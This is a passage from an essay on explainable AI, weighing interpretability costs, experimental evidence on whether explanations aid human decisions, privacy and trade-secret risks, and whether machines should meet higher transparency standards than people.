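Speith accepts that making a system explainable may take extra computing resources and so lower its performance. His own argument graph is an example. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found an "interpretability tax" in which methods that search for especially compact models take significantly longer to train. They didn't test opaque models. In TabArena's 2025 figures, EBM took about three times as long to train and tune as LightGBM, but a fifth as long as RealMLP, an opaque neural network.

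Skilled work may be a bigger expense. Someone has to decide which features are meaningful and what form of model people in the field can read, and Rudin concedes that many organisations have no analysts trained to do this. She thinks the effort is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions because a flawed model costs more. That is plausible for a model that many courts will share, but less so for one that only a small clinic will use.

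### Deliveries lost to a moral rule

A robot that obeys moral principles can score lower on its task even if it never explains anything. Let *A* be all its options, *P* the ones its principles permit, and *U* the task score. Since *P* is part of *A*,

max *U* over *P* ≤ max *U* over *A*

Suppose the robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge makes ten deliveries an hour if it may push people into the water, and eight if it has to wait for them. Recording its reasons takes negligible time.

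| | Gives no reasons | Gives its reasons |
|---|---|---|
| May push people off | 10 | 10 |
| Must wait for them | 8 | 8 |

The rule accounts for both lost deliveries, since the callous robot could explain its decisions perfectly well. The loss also depends on what the score counts. If the score subtracted points for people in the water, the robot that waits would score higher.

Explanations often lead to constraints, so it's easy to blame an explanation for a drop in performance that a constraint caused. If an explanation shows that a hiring system penalises Black applicants and the company forbids this, the ban may make the system less accurate at reproducing the company's past decisions.

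The robot makes fewer deliveries if designers choose a cruder rule to keep the explanation short, such as waiting whenever anyone is on the bridge, even when the robot could pass safely.

### Do explanations help people decide?

Herbert, the manager who decides on April's application with advice from a system, hopes explanations will help him choose better candidates. Experiments offer little support for this so far. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

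Readable models can have a similar problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates. But they were no better at following the model when they should, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. Speith also warns that badly designed explanations can confuse users and lower their performance.

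Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found no clear benefit from adding explanations to an AI's answers. Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people did better with an explained AI than with no AI, but no better than with an AI that gave only its answer. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and that explanations made no significant difference.

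In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when checking the AI's answer took much less effort than solving the maze. This suggests that the ward robot should give nurses information they can easily check, such as the exact battery reading shown on its gauge.

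On average, then, explanations seem to have little effect on accuracy. These experiments used tasks with known answers, so they can't show whether explanations improve moral judgement. They also aren't evidence against the claim that Herbert needs an explanation to be responsible for his decision.

### Giving away too much

Explanations can reveal information that should stay private. If the robot tells a relative that it saved its charge for two other patients who would probably need resuscitating, she learns something about their health. A general statement about "other patients" would protect their privacy better but give her less to check.

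Explanations can also reveal the model itself. For a linear model *f*(*x*) = *w* · *x*, the gradient is *w* for every input, so a single gradient explanation reveals all the weights. Without that explanation, a competitor would need about as many queries as the model has input features. Speith agrees that people could exploit such information maliciously, but replies that experts consider secrecy a poor basis for security, which is one reason they often prefer open software.

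Rudin has a similar reply to the worry that people will game a system they understand. If a credit score measures creditworthiness well, people who try to raise it will become more creditworthy. Her argument works only if the score measures what matters. For example, a patient who learns which words make the robot hurry can use them without being more ill.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with because secrecy often makes the product profitable. Nobody would pay for three rules that anyone can copy. COMPAS's own documentation suggests that people could interpret the model if the company published it. Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. She also makes a milder proposal, which would require sellers to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The milder rule looks better suited to the current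 evidence, since buyers would see the size of any accuracy gap in their own case and the rule wouldn't assume that the gap is zero.

### Aspirin and the case for accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argues that proven accuracy can matter more than explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that lithium's effect on mood is still poorly understood. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible account of why a treatment should work is weaker evidence than a careful test showing that it does. He thinks diagnostic systems should meet the same standard.

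This is a strong argument against rejecting a well-tested system merely because it is opaque, but it depends on testing the effects of using the system. A trial of aspirin shows what happens when doctors give people aspirin. The pneumonia network was accurate about who had died under existing hospital care, but that didn't show who would be safe at home. A trial that sent asthmatics home could have exposed the fault, but patients might have died in it. Inspecting the additive model exposed the same fault without putting patients at risk.

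The argument also depends on being able to check the system's results. The hospital can check whether the robot correctly estimates its battery charge or a patient's needs, so it may reasonably prefer an opaque model that makes those estimates better. It has no comparable test of whether the robot was right to leave one patient to help others later, so accuracy can't replace an explanation for that decision.

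### Are machines held to a higher standard?

Human decisions are often opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that people have poor access to the causes of their own decisions. They worry that regulators demand more of machines because they overestimate how transparent people are. We normally accept a person's beliefs and goals as an explanation of a decision without asking about their neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of machines should usually be of the same kind, rather than descriptions of their internal machinery.

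In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard under which algorithms should, in some situations, be more transparent than people. They apply this to automated transport. A crash shows why this is reasonable. An insurance agent may be satisfied with an explanation in terms of beliefs, such as "The car took the wall for heavy rain." But an engineer has to find out why the car made a mistake that few human drivers would make, because every car with the same software may repeat it.

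There are other reasons to hold machines to a higher standard than people. A biased hiring system may affect applicants to hundreds of companies, not just the people who apply to one manager. Engineers can also rerun a system with changed inputs, which makes that standard easier to meet and more useful.

Zerilli and colleagues are still right about what most people need to hear. A relative who asks about a robot's decision on the ward should get the kind of answer a good nurse would give about her own decision, with the reasons but not the technical details. But when we judge a nurse's reasons, we can draw on long experience of how people think and when they deceive themselves. We have much less experience with robots, so somebody has to check the robot's answer against what happened inside it.
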